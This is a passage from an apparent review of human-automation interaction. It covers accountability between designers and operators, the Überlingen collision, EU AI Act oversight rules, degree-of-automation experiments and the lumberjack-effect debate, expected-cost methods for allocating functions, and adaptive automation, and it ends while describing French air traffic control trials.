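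The wording of a message also affects how responsibility is divided between the designer and the operator. A display can give neutral facts, advice, a recommendation, an instruction or an order, and each step leaves the operator less to decide. A command such as "Increase cooling" therefore replaces the operator's diagnosis with that of the designer, who could only imagine the situation.

The designer is often nominally responsible for protecting the plant with an automatic shutdown, and the operator for keeping production going within the limits it sets. But designers are seldom completely confident in their automatic systems, so they also tell operators to check that the shutdown works and to step in if it does not. The designer and the operator then share a single decision. To know when to override the system, the operator needs the designer's reasons, but rarely has them. Rasmussen and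 Goodstein report that plants that ask their suppliers for these reasons may have to search through the minutes of old project meetings.

In an emergency, the operator diagnoses the fault and the designer's written procedure supplies the remedy. If managers treat the procedure as an order, the operator will sometimes have to apply the wrong remedy, because real faults vary more than the designer's categories. Rasmussen and Goodstein would treat the operator as the designer's representative on site, who may adapt the procedure. They want designers to give operators their models of the plant and tools for analysing live data, instead of trying to work out every answer beforehand.

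This would increase the operator's real influence, and so make it fairer to hold the operator to account. It would also mean that an operator who adapts a procedure and gets it wrong has to defend the change, and can't use a bad order as an excuse. Managers who want operators to use their judgement therefore have to accept some reasonable mistakes, which the managers at the dairy seemed reluctant to do.

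### The case for one named person

Under US federal regulations, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and is the final authority on its operation, however much of the flying the autopilot does. This rule is simpler than dividing accountability among designers, managers, regulators and operators, though dividing it may seem fairer when all of them contribute to an accident.

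There are good reasons for this rule. In an emergency, everyone on board knows who decides. The rule pairs accountability with authority, so a pilot who must answer for the flight can also refuse to take off. Dividing accountability among many people can leave nobody answerable, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands. Elish agrees that holding people to account is reasonable, since a machine cannot answer to society in a way that serves justice. Accountability may also improve the work, since the pilots in Mosier's study who felt accountable checked the automation more often.

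These reasons support naming somebody, but they don't show that it should be the person nearest the controls. If the reactor's agent can open the valve before anyone could react, the engineer who approved the agent's limits has authority over that action and the operator on shift does not. A plant could hold that engineer accountable for the agent's automatic actions and the operator accountable for any order or considered veto, as long as it settled this before an accident. Naming one person need not excuse the others, since an investigation can still examine the design and the management.

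### Überlingen: a machine's command against a human order

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying at the same height on crossing paths near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that issues commands to climb or descend. TCAS is a monitor with a command display, so the pilots must carry out the manoeuvre themselves. The units on the two aircraft coordinate, so that if one crew is instructed to climb, the other is instructed to descend.

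Forty-three seconds before the collision, a controller in Zurich who had noticed the conflict late told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing what TCAS had instructed either crew to do. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

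In their 2004 report, Germany's accident investigators named the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending as the immediate causes. They also identified underlying problems. The rules on what to do when TCAS and a controller disagreed were incomplete and partly contradictory. The controller was covering two workstations alone because a colleague was resting, a practice the Swiss air traffic company had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone line and part of the controller's collision warning.

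In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS command at once, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the command. Once a pilot reports such a command, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. During the manoeuvre, the controller is no longer responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others affected by the manoeuvre.

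The rule gives priority to the machine because the two crews receive coordinated commands, so a crew that uses its own judgement can turn the other's correct response into a collision. The rule also changes all three kinds of responsibility. It suspends the controller's duty while the controller cannot usefully carry it out. The pilots still fly the manoeuvre by hand, but they are meant to have almost no influence on its direction, by Douer and Meyer's measure. They remain accountable for obeying, and for recognising the rare case where obeying would be dangerous.

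In 2004, a man whose wife and two children had died in the collision killed the controller. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic company, including managers, of negligent homicide. The managers' convictions show that the people who arranged the work can also be held accountable.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has turned some of these concerns into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. (Aircraft mostly come under separate aviation law.) The article requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

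- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses a high-risk system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

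Article 14 is about the overseer, but it requires the provider to do most of the work. This fits Rasmussen and Goodstein's view of the designer as a decision maker. The article does not specify how much an overseer must influence the results or make the overseer personally liable for them. It also does not require every system to be a servant, so an agent with a stop button could comply if its overseer had enough time and information to use it.

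The hardest part is verifying that people can do in practice what the article requires of them. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists, but needs a realistic trial to learn whether an overseer would press it in time. A single approval button may satisfy a checklist without giving the overseer a real choice. Teaching overseers about automation bias may not be enough either, since the students who learned about it in Skitka's experiment still missed just as many unannounced events.

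These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

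## What experiments comparing degrees of automation found

A designer choosing between a monitor and a servant for the same reactor needs to know how well people do the same job with each, and how they cope when it fails. People usually expect more automation to help while it works and hurt when it stops. An agent that regulates the cooling would make the operator's job easier, but if it failed with the reactor at 188 °C, the operator would have to take over valves that the agent had been controlling for months.

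Researchers call this the routine-failure trade-off. They also call it the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. They disagree about how large it is and whether it occurs at all in places such as nuclear control rooms.

### Two early experiments

Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task and an expert system to help with it. The automation ranged over their five levels, from none to full. When the expert system failed, participants with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions. Full automation harmed situation awareness more than the intermediate levels did.

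Endsley and Kiris thought the cause was a shift from active to passive thinking. People who choose a route themselves have to work out why it is better than the others, but they can skip that step when they watch a computer choose. The participants had no second task that could have distracted them.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber looked at which part of a job the computer takes over. They split a control task into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Each level of automation assigned these functions to the person, the computer or both. Thirty people worked at various levels, and the automation failed several times.

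While the computer was working, performance improved most when it carried out the actions. After it failed, however, people recovered less well if it had been acting for them. This counts against even a servant that acts only on orders, since an operator who always tells it to open the cooling valve may be slow to open it by hand.

Participants performed worse when they and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. This casts some doubt on Woods's hope that a person and a machine will do better together, though other ways of sharing the work might work better.

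The two experiments' results for situation awareness also seem to conflict. In the 1999 experiment, people had better awareness and a lower workload when the computer selected the option, although performance improved only slightly. Endsley has since suggested that automation can free people to take in more information, but that the benefit disappears when they have other tasks. Although that may be true in general, it does not explain this difference, because neither experiment included a second task.

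### Pooling 18 experiments

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues look back on a meta-analysis that three of them published with Huiyang Li in 2014. It pooled the results of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

The team ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work at 0. It then ranked the same conditions by each outcome, giving two conditions the same rank if the experiment had found no statistically significant difference between them.

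Kendall's tau, written τ, measures how well two rankings agree. It compares the conditions in pairs:

τ = (C − D) / √(P × Q)

C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. P is the number of pairs not tied in the first ranking, and Q is the number not tied in the second.

Suppose an experiment compares manual control, a monitor and a servant, which makes three pairs. If performance improves significantly at each step, τ is +1. If the monitor and the servant both beat manual control but do not differ from each other, C is 2, D is 0, P is 3 and Q is 2, so τ is 2/√6, or about +0.82. If performance gets worse at each step, τ is −1.

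The team averaged τ across experiments for each outcome. "Return-to-manual performance" is how well people did the task by hand after the automation failed completely.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.509 | .0005 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
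| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

As the degree of automation rose, people tended to perform better and with less effort while the automation worked, but worse after it failed. The p-value is the probability of getting an average at least as far from zero as the one observed, in the expected direction, if automation had no effect.

The benefit to routine performance is the only solid result of the four. The tests were one-sided, meaning they looked for an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values, leaving only routine performance below the usual threshold of .05. The workload result is even weaker, because the published test statistic (t = −1.284, from 12 experiments) corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about .11, not .056.

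The results also varied a lot between experiments, which the averages don't show. Of the 11 experiments that measured situation awareness, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose. For workload, six experiments found a fall, four found no effect and two found a rise.

Ranking the results allowed the team to include experiments that had not reported effect sizes, but it discarded the effect sizes that other experiments had reported. A half-second delay and a lost aircraft can each produce a τ of −1. A tie may mean that automation made no difference, or that the experiment had too few participants to detect one. The reactor's designer therefore cannot use an average τ of −.337 to estimate how many seconds of delay, or how many accidents, a more automated system would cause.

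A single ranking can also hide which function matters. The meta-analysis gives Endsley and Kaber's experiment a τ of +.025 for return-to-manual performance, which is practically no relationship. Yet their main finding about failures was that people recovered worse when the computer had been carrying out the actions. The effect depended on that function and did not increase steadily along the scale.

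The situation awareness figure also needs care because the experiments measured awareness in different ways. Some tested directly what participants knew. In others, the researchers inferred poor awareness from mistakes, such as following wrong advice or missing something the aid had failed to report. Those mistakes matter to an operator whatever their cause, but people who know what the gauges read can still make them because they trust the aid too much.

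### The boundary between analysing and choosing

The most useful suggestion for designers came from a follow-up analysis of six experiments that compared an aid that helped people understand the situation with one that also chose an action or carried it out. The trade-off looked much steeper in these experiments, with an average τ of +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance.

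The explanation offered is close to Endsley and Kiris's: choosing an action keeps a person's understanding of the situation in working order.

Aids in the same role can fall on different sides of this boundary. A monitor that displays "reactor overheating" is on the analysis side, while one that displays "increase cooling" is recommending an action, although neither can operate a valve. A consultant crosses the boundary when it moves from explaining a fault to recommending a remedy, and a servant crosses it when it proposes its own cooling sequence. If the operator devises the sequence and orders the servant to carry it out, the operator is still choosing. Agents normally choose for themselves. A designer worried about failures may therefore learn more from asking who chooses the action than from asking whether the aid can act.

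But the evidence for such a sharp boundary is thin. Only two of the six experiments, by Reichenbach and colleagues (2011) and Manzey and colleagues (2012), seem to have measured return-to-manual performance. Their values of −1 and −.816 average about −.91, which is close to the published figure. Both experiments came from the same small group in Berlin, which included two of the meta-analysts. The meta-analysts also drew this comparison after seeing the main results. Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, one of the six, gives some independent support, since wrong commands did more harm than wrong status reports, but it tested bad advice rather than a complete breakdown.

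The boundary also does not fit Endsley and Kaber's results neatly, because they found that carrying out actions mattered most for recovery. The loss of practice that Bainbridge warned about may explain this.

The meta-analysis also found no degree of automation that gave people the benefits without added risk after a failure, which cast doubt on the idea that a medium degree is best. Its narrower advice was to keep operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions when manual takeover is a serious concern.

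### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning argued in 2018 that results from such experiments may not apply to professionals running complicated plants, and looked separately at the four that did not use students. More automation improved routine performance in one, worsened it in another and made no significant difference in the other two. Only one of the four measured return-to-manual performance, and three measured situation awareness. None of these measurements showed an effect.

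That is a fair reason not to apply the averages to a power station, but it is much weaker evidence that the trade-off is absent there. One of the four experiments had only six participants and another had three in each condition, so either could easily have missed a real effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning then reported a test with licensed nuclear operators in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). The data came from a 2002 experiment at the Halden laboratory, in a simulator of a whole plant. Eight crews of three worked with a computerised procedure system, once by hand and once at each of three degrees of automation.

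The crews began with a half-hour test of the plant's pressure relief system, in which 16 pilot valves opened and closed. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open, and the automated procedure could not continue. Later, a disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown brought the relief system into use again. Each time, the crew had to notice the stuck valve and close a separate block valve before the plant lost too much coolant.

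More automation did not make the crews significantly worse at handling the failure, and it did not reduce their workload. Their measured situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

The operators' opinions were less favourable. Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, report that crews rated cooperation with the system as worse, and staying involved as harder, when it was more automated. The effect sizes were 0.41 for cooperation and 0.20 for staying involved, compared with 0.30 for the improvement in situation awareness, the finding that attracted most attention.

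The slides also describe an earlier experiment, in a French simulator, that fits half of the expected pattern. People carried out routine procedures more efficiently with automation, but it had no detectable effect on their workload, their awareness or how well they handled failures. The experiment is weak evidence about real control rooms because most participants were engineers, not licensed operators, and they worked alone instead of in crews and did not have to use the system.

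#### The 2020 reply

In 2020, Wickens and colleagues made five objections to the nuclear study. They pointed out that the relief system had failed, but the procedure system had not. In the reactor example, a servant that still works might make it easier to cope with a broken pump. To test the lumberjack effect, they wanted the aid itself to stop working or give wrong instructions.

Their second objection was to the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. An operator can know that a relief valve is important without knowing whether it is open. This objection is persuasive and makes the reported rise in awareness hard to interpret.

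Wickens and colleagues also thought the study gave too little weight to the operators' complaints and had too few crews to establish that automation made no difference. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could test whether automation harmed performance after a failure, but could not compare any harm with the benefit beforehand.

These objections show only that the study did not fully test the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues accept that whether the trade-off occurs in control rooms is still an open question.

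Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). To deal with the small sample, they added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. The degree of automation still had no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). They put the statistical power of this larger analysis, its chance of detecting a real effect, at 94%. That figure depends on the size of the effect they were looking for, but the reanalysis makes a large loss of performance in these tasks less likely.

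#### Endsley's criticism

In a 2024 commentary, Mica Endsley disagreed with Wickens and colleagues about the stuck valve, which she considered a realistic example of the problems automation encounters. She shared most of their other concerns and added some of her own. Every scenario involved a stuck valve, so the crews would hardly have been surprised after the first one. The work also followed a checklist, and she thought it lacked the competing tasks that make people lose track of automation.

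Jamieson and Skraaning rejected the last point because the crews were diagnosing several problems while watching the rest of the plant. They also reported that the stuck valve continued to cause trouble. Some crews found the solution, while others tried less effective approaches or never solved the problem. This counters the suggestion that the task had become trivial, but it doesn't address the point about surprise, because a crew can expect a fault and still struggle to fix it. Real operators may wait years for their first fault.

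Endsley also argued that the lumberjack effect is probabilistic, so a few experiments that fail to find it do not refute it. She cited 26 aviation accidents and incidents involving automation, and classed 58% of them as involving people who were out of the loop or had poor situation awareness. Those cases show that experienced professionals have these problems outside the laboratory, but they cannot show that the problems become more common as automation increases, because nobody counted the flights on which the same automation worked well or prevented an accident.

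Her point about probability is right, but it makes the claim harder to test. If the effect depends on competing tasks, display clarity and training, a designer has to account for all three before using the claim to predict anything.

#### What counts as an automation failure

Part of this disagreement is about the word "failure". Skraaning and Jamieson address it in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argue that some definitions are too narrow to include important accidents, while others are so broad that researchers cannot tell what an experiment has tested. They propose three main categories:

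- In an elementary failure, the automation loses a function, for example because its power supply or software fails.
- In a systemic failure, the automation runs as programmed but receives bad data, meets conditions it was not designed for or conflicts with another system.
- In a human-automation interaction breakdown, the design does not suit the people using it, for example because it hides a change of mode.

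In the reactor, a servant that stops working has had an elementary failure. If a drifting thermometer makes the servant cool a reactor that is at normal temperature, the failure is systemic. If an operator types "60" in the wrong mode, the failure is an interaction breakdown. Mistakes by operators and organisations are listed separately.

A servant that breaks down completely stops moving the valves, and the operator's main problem is to take over, but one with a faulty thermometer still seems to be doing its job, so the operator first has to realise that something is wrong. The meta-analysis's figure for return-to-manual performance covers only complete breakdowns, so we can infer little from it about how operators handle a faulty thermometer.

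Experiments have neglected systemic failures. When Kanaan and Donmez applied Skraaning and Jamieson's list of failure types to research on automated driving, they found only two studies that had included a systemic failure. Endsley objects that nobody has shown that people respond differently to the various types on the list. That is true, but experimenters can hardly find out without testing more of them.

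### Automatic route-setting on the railway

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation*, compared three degrees of automation that British rail signallers already used. Six signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there, controlled simulated trains in their own area.

At the lowest degree of automation, the operators set every route themselves. In the middle condition, they could set up fixed paths, and the system acted as a servant by assigning these to each arriving train. At the highest degree, the system was an agent that chose routes from the timetable and settled conflicts between trains. A separate safety system prevented conflicting routes in all three conditions.

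Each session lasted half an hour, and the signallers rated their workload every two minutes on a scale from 1 to 9. After 15 minutes, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station, and the signallers had to send trains around it.

| | Manual route-setting | Fixed automatic routes | Timetable-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload before the closure | 4.40 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
| Workload after the closure | 5.52 | 4.37 | 3.69 |
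| Performance over the whole session | 75.2% | 81.8% | 84.8% |

Workload was lowest throughout with the agent, but it also rose most steeply when the platform closed. Signallers suddenly had to put electronic reminders on the track to stop the agent from sending trains there. They had spent about six minutes in every 15 leaning back and watching, compared with 22 seconds when they set the routes by hand.

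Performance was significantly better with either kind of automation than with none, but the two kinds did not differ significantly. Balfe and colleagues suggest that the simpler system may provide much of the benefit at lower cost. With only six participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for the agent. Even so, a railway would still need a reason to pay for the agent.

The agent also kept working after the closure, so this was not an automation failure. It could not handle the situation reliably by itself, but the signallers knew from the announcement that they had to step in. The simulator gave one performance score for the whole half hour, so the results do not show separately how well people did after the closure. Balfe and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, because they had no validated measure for signalling. Their experiment supports the claim that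 automation improves routine performance, and it did so with real experts, but it did not test how performance suffers when automation fails.

### Computer-based nuclear procedures

When nuclear operators follow emergency procedures on paper, they have to find the relevant readings elsewhere and keep their place in several documents if faults overlap. Computer-based procedures, like those the Idaho crews tried, can show live readings, and some can also carry out steps. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) write that automation may reduce workload in an emergency but may also reduce situation awareness and lead operators to trust the system too much or too little.

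One set of experiments compared paper procedures, electronic procedures and more automated computer-based ones. With the more automated procedures, operators performed better and had a lower mental workload, but their situation awareness was poorer. This is consistent with the 2014 meta-analysis but contradicts the rise in awareness at Halden. Neither result reliably applies to every computer-based procedure, because awareness may improve when the system displays the reason for each step and decline when it only ticks the steps off.

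*Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, a report by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, comes closer to comparing a servant with an agent. It describes two simulator studies of emergency procedures. Participants worked as reactor operators in a crew of three, under either management by consent or management by exception.

Management by exception did not consistently reduce workload. In some scenarios it made people feel busier and more pressed for time, particularly on simpler tasks. The operator still has to check the action, and now has to do so before the system goes ahead. On a simple task, approving an action may be easier than watching for one to stop.

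People sometimes responded faster under management by exception, on both the main task and a secondary one, but the improvement depended on the task. Participants' trust in the system did not differ significantly between the two arrangements. Their initial tendency to trust automation better predicted how they used it and what they thought of it.

These results do not favour either arrangement in general, so the reactor's designer cannot assume that replacing the approval button with a veto will relieve a busy operator. The designer needs to test the change on the actual task and measure workload as well as speed.

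### Newer forms of automation

Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* pools studies from 2000 to 2025 of adaptive automation, which changes what it does as conditions change. Across those studies, adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. These results are encouraging for systems that can change roles, but they do not show which fixed role is best when an operator has only one.

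A single generative AI program may gather information, analyse it, choose an answer and produce the finished work. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) argues that nobody yet knows whether the lumberjack effect applies to people who use such programs. The commentary contrasts them with the trained operators, working in limited domains, who took part in the classic research, but it overstates the difference, since most participants in the experiments behind the 2014 meta-analysis were students who had practised a laboratory task. Those students still had a defined task and a researcher who knew when the automation had failed. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice on an unfamiliar subject may have no manual skill to fall back on, and may never find out that the answer was wrong.

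## Choosing a role for a task, fixed or changing

No role did best in every experiment, so a designer has to choose one for each task. One traditional method is to list what people and machines each do well. In a well-known list that Paul Fitts edited in 1951, people were better at improvising, recognising patterns and exercising judgement, and machines were better at responding quickly, repeating routine work and doing many things at once. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes two other traditional methods. One is to automate everything the technology allows and leave people the rest, and the other is to give each task to the person or machine, whichever costs less.

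The list does not determine whether a computer should open the reactor's cooling valve, because the task requires both a quick response and judgement. Inagaki quotes Sheridan's complaint that designers need task-specific data to use such a list, and that these data are mostly unavailable. Sheridan would keep the facts on the list but stop treating people and machines as competitors, because they complement each other.

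### The expected cost of mistakes

Designers who do have data can put numbers on the choice. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, compare a person and a machine by the average cost of their decisions. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

expected cost = p × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × false-action rate × cost of a false action

Here p is the probability of a real failure at any one check. A miss means doing nothing when there is a failure, and a false action means acting when there is none. The designer works out the expected cost of giving the task to the person and of giving it to the machine, and chooses the option with the lower cost.

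Suppose the reactor is really overheating at 1 check in 100, and a miss costs 1,000 in some unit of money. The machine misses 1% of real cases and opens the cooling valve at 5% of the checks when nothing is wrong. The operator misses 20% of real cases but acts falsely only 1% of the time. A false action takes cooling water from the next unit. If that unit can spare the water, a false action might cost 10:

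- Machine: 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.595
- Human: 0.01 × 0.20 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0.01 × 10 = 2.099

The machine's expected cost is much lower, so it should decide. But if the next unit is halfway through a delicate batch and a false action costs 100, the machine's expected cost rises to 5.05 and the operator's to only 2.99, so the operator should decide. The two expected costs are equal when a false action costs about 48.

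The result is also sensitive to p. If a false action costs 100, the machine is the better choice when the reactor is overheating at more than about 2% of checks, so a designer who knows only that p is between 1% and 3% cannot tell which to choose.

The published method also counts the benefits of correct decisions. A designer can include these in the simpler formula by setting the cost of a miss to the full difference in value between catching a failure and missing it, and the cost of a false action to the full difference between correctly not acting and acting when nothing has failed.

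A more serious limitation is that the example compares a person alone with a machine alone, whereas most decision aids work with an operator. Sheridan and Parasuraman say that their method can also compare modes of automation, but the designer then needs the error rates of the operator and the aid together. For example, a servant might propose opening the valve and wait for approval. If the operator judges each proposal as well as they would judge the reactor unaided, and the two err independently, the valve opens unnecessarily only when both wrongly judge that the reactor is overheating. This happens in 0.05% of checks when nothing is wrong. But when the reactor is overheating, the valve stays shut if either of them misses it, which happens 20.8% of the time.

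| Who decides | Expected cost if a false action costs 10 | Expected cost if a false action costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0.595 | 5.05 |
| Human alone | 2.099 | 2.99 |
| Machine proposes, human approves | 2.085 | 2.13 |

The servant has the lowest expected loss of the three when false actions do serious harm. When they do little harm, asking for approval mostly gives the operator a chance to reject good proposals. This comparison assumes that the operator checks each proposal and that the operator and the machine make errors independently. Both assumptions favor the servant. If the operator approves everything, the servant's expected loss is the same as the machine's, and one drifting thermometer can mislead both the operator and the machine.

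The formula does not include time, so a correct decision after nine minutes counts the same as one after nine seconds. It also treats the error rates as fixed, although an operator who has left the valve to a machine for months may miss more than 20% of real cases when the machine breaks down. Finally, it compares options by their average outcome, but a company that could not survive a single miss might prefer the option with the least bad worst case. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value.

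Some engineers would object to the sum itself. IAEA's *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992) notes an argument that reliability figures for hardware, software and people differ too much in meaning to combine in one equation. It expresses less confidence in the human figures, because stress, training and many other conditions change how people perform. This is a good reason to distrust a small difference between options, but it matters less when one option costs several times as much as the other under every plausible set of figures.

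### Task features that favour each role

Even without reliable error rates, five features can help a designer choose a role: the time available, whether anyone can undo a mistake, how reliable the aid is, how novel the situations are, and whether the operator can check the aid's work. The table's entries are starting points based on the experiments and accidents already described.

| Feature | Consultant | Monitor | Servant | Agent |
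|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Enough to ask, judge the answer and act | Enough to act after a warning | Enough to give an order or judge a proposal, but perhaps not to do the work by hand | Too little for a person to decide |
| Reversibility | A wrong action would be hard to undo | A wrong action would be hard to undo | A wrong action would be hard to undo, and the operator can judge it first | A wrong action is easy to undo, or waiting would do more harm |
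| Reliability of the aid | Can be moderate if the operator can spot bad answers | Few misses, and few enough false alarms that operators still respond | Must carry out orders reliably; proposals can be weaker if the operator really checks them | High in every situation where it may act |
| Novelty | Unfamiliar problems, if the aid can show the consequences of a plan | Faults with recognisable signs | Familiar actions in pursuit of a new goal | Familiar situations that the designer can specify |
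| Checking | The operator has other evidence to compare with the answer | The operator can confirm the warning | The operator can see what the servant will do before approving it | The operator has no time to check, so testing has to come first |

The features can point to different roles. Suppose the reactor also has an emergency injection, a chemical that stops the reaction and ruins the batch. Nobody can undo the injection, which favours a servant. If the temperature is rising by 2 °C a minute, the operator has time to approve it. At 20 °C a minute, there may not be time, and waiting for approval could do more damage than ruining the batch. An agent is then the better choice, even though the injection is still irreversible.

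Opening the cooling valve is easier to undo, so the designer might let an agent do it in both cases. The same computer would then have different roles for two actions in one emergency.

An agent can also be very limited. When the ground-proximity warning sounded before the 1995 crash near Cali, the crew applied maximum thrust to climb but forgot to retract the speed brakes, which they had extended to descend. Inagaki argues that automation could reasonably have retracted the brakes, because a pilot would hardly ever want full thrust and speed brakes together, and that this could have prevented the crash. Retracting the brakes was a much safer job for automation than interpreting the crew's incomplete beacon entry, because the pilots' intention was clear and only seconds remained.

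### Nuclear guidance on assigning functions

The 1992 nuclear guidance sorts functions into four groups. Designers must automate functions beyond human ability, such as very fast responses or processing large amounts of data. They should preferably also automate functions that people can perform but that are long, monotonous or risky. People should keep work that needs flexibility or rules of thumb, including the response to extreme accidents that nobody has specified in advance. People and machines share the rest, as when a computer detects and displays a fault and the operator decides what to do.

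The IAEA's guidance agrees with the table about time and novelty but seems to contradict it about reversibility. The IAEA advises designers not to give people functions in which errors would be severe or hard to correct, but Patriot's record suggests that a person should approve an irreversible action.

The disagreement comes from two different kinds of mistake, acting wrongly and failing to act. In a nuclear emergency, failing to act is usually the irreversible mistake, since an unnecessary shutdown mainly means lost production. With a missile battery, firing at the wrong aircraft is irreversible too. Designers therefore need to judge separately how bad each mistake would be, as the expected-value formula requires.

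The guidance recommends automating the most rigid procedures first. It calls following fixed steps "hard manual" control, a form of automation in which the operator is one of the components. Planning, diagnosing and devising new strategies are "soft manual" control, which suits people better. The guidance also warns that designers may leave a function to operators only because nobody has specified it precisely, whether or not operators can do it well.

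Automating all the hard manual work could leave an operator with long idle periods and a few very difficult moments. The IAEA therefore wants designers to consider the whole job instead of one function at a time. It points out that machines come in many sizes, while a plant can only add staff one whole person at a time.

Its strongest advice is that designers should, if possible, avoid returning a task to the operator when the automation fails, because they usually chose a machine to do something people could not. This rules out the common plan of having an agent run the process with the operator as backup. A second automatic controller would often be a better backup for the reactor, provided it did not depend on the same thermometer.

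The IAEA also wants automation to fail gradually, so that operators do not suddenly have to take over. Bainbridge wanted failures to be obvious, because a gradual failure is hard to notice. The two recommendations are compatible if the display shows the failure at once while the automated functions shut down in stages.

According to the guidance, several divisions of work may be satisfactory, and there is rarely a single best one. It recommends repeatedly assigning functions and evaluating the result, with experienced operators and, where possible, a full simulator. This is slower than filling in a table of features, but it can reveal problems in how the functions interact.

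### Roles that change during operation

In the expected-value example, the better choice depended on whether the next unit could spare its cooling water. That could change several times a day, so any fixed role would sometimes be wrong.

Pilots already change how they divide the work with their autopilot during a flight. Inagaki describes a typical flight in which they steer and control the altitude themselves at take-off, hand over altitude control during the climb, and hand over both during the cruise. They may take back either one during the descent. Keeping the same division of work from take-off to landing would be impractical.

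Adaptive automation changes the division of work in response to conditions such as the operator's workload or performance. Researchers often call a system "adaptive" only if it makes the change itself, and "adaptable" if the operator makes it. *Human automation interaction research* (2013) describes adaptive automation as replacing the one-time division of functions that was usual after the Second World War. Inagaki traces the idea to a 1974 US Air Force project in which a pilot and a computer sometimes chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action.

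Designers have three main ways to trigger a change:

- A critical event, such as a second alarm. This is simple to build, but the same event may overload one operator and hardly trouble another.
- A measurement of the operator, such as heart rate or performance. This suits the individual, but people may dislike the sensors, and a drop in performance appears only after help was needed.
- A model that predicts when the operator will be overloaded. This could provide help in time, but good models of people are hard to build.

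Switching control too often can disrupt performance, as it did in one experiment that Inagaki reviews, where a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. The reactor could have this problem if the agent took over whenever the operator had more than five alarms to deal with and withdrew at five or fewer. If the count moved back and forth between five and six, control of the valve would keep switching between the operator and the agent. To avoid this, a designer could have the agent take over at six alarms but withdraw only when the count fell to two.

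The operator also has to know who is doing what. The IAEA requires displays to show this at all times and to draw attention to any automatic change. Inagaki gives the example of a car with adaptive cruise control that is following the car ahead when another vehicle cuts in. If the system is still following the first car but the driver believes it has detected the new vehicle, both may fail to brake. The display needs to show which vehicle the system is following, not just that cruise control is on.

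### Sharing conflicts in French air traffic control

French researchers tested changing roles with professional air traffic controllers in the early 1990s. Each sector of French airspace has a radar controller, who talks to pilots and keeps aircraft apart, and a planning controller, who looks further ahead and coordinates with neighbouring sectors. *Cooperation between Humans and Machines* (Lemoine, Debernard and colleagues, 1996) describes trials of SAINTEX, an expert system that could take over some of the radar controller's conflicts. It could resolve only simple conflicts, between two aircraft in level flight, by turning one of them.

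In the first trial, nine qualified controllers managed simulated traffic of 40 to 50 aircraft an hour, with about 20 conflicts. The researchers had made the traffic heavy enough to overload them. Each controller worked in three conditions:

- Without SAINTEX.
- With SAINTEX, allocating the conflicts themselves. Every conflict started with the controller, who could hand a suitable one to SAINTEX and later take it back.
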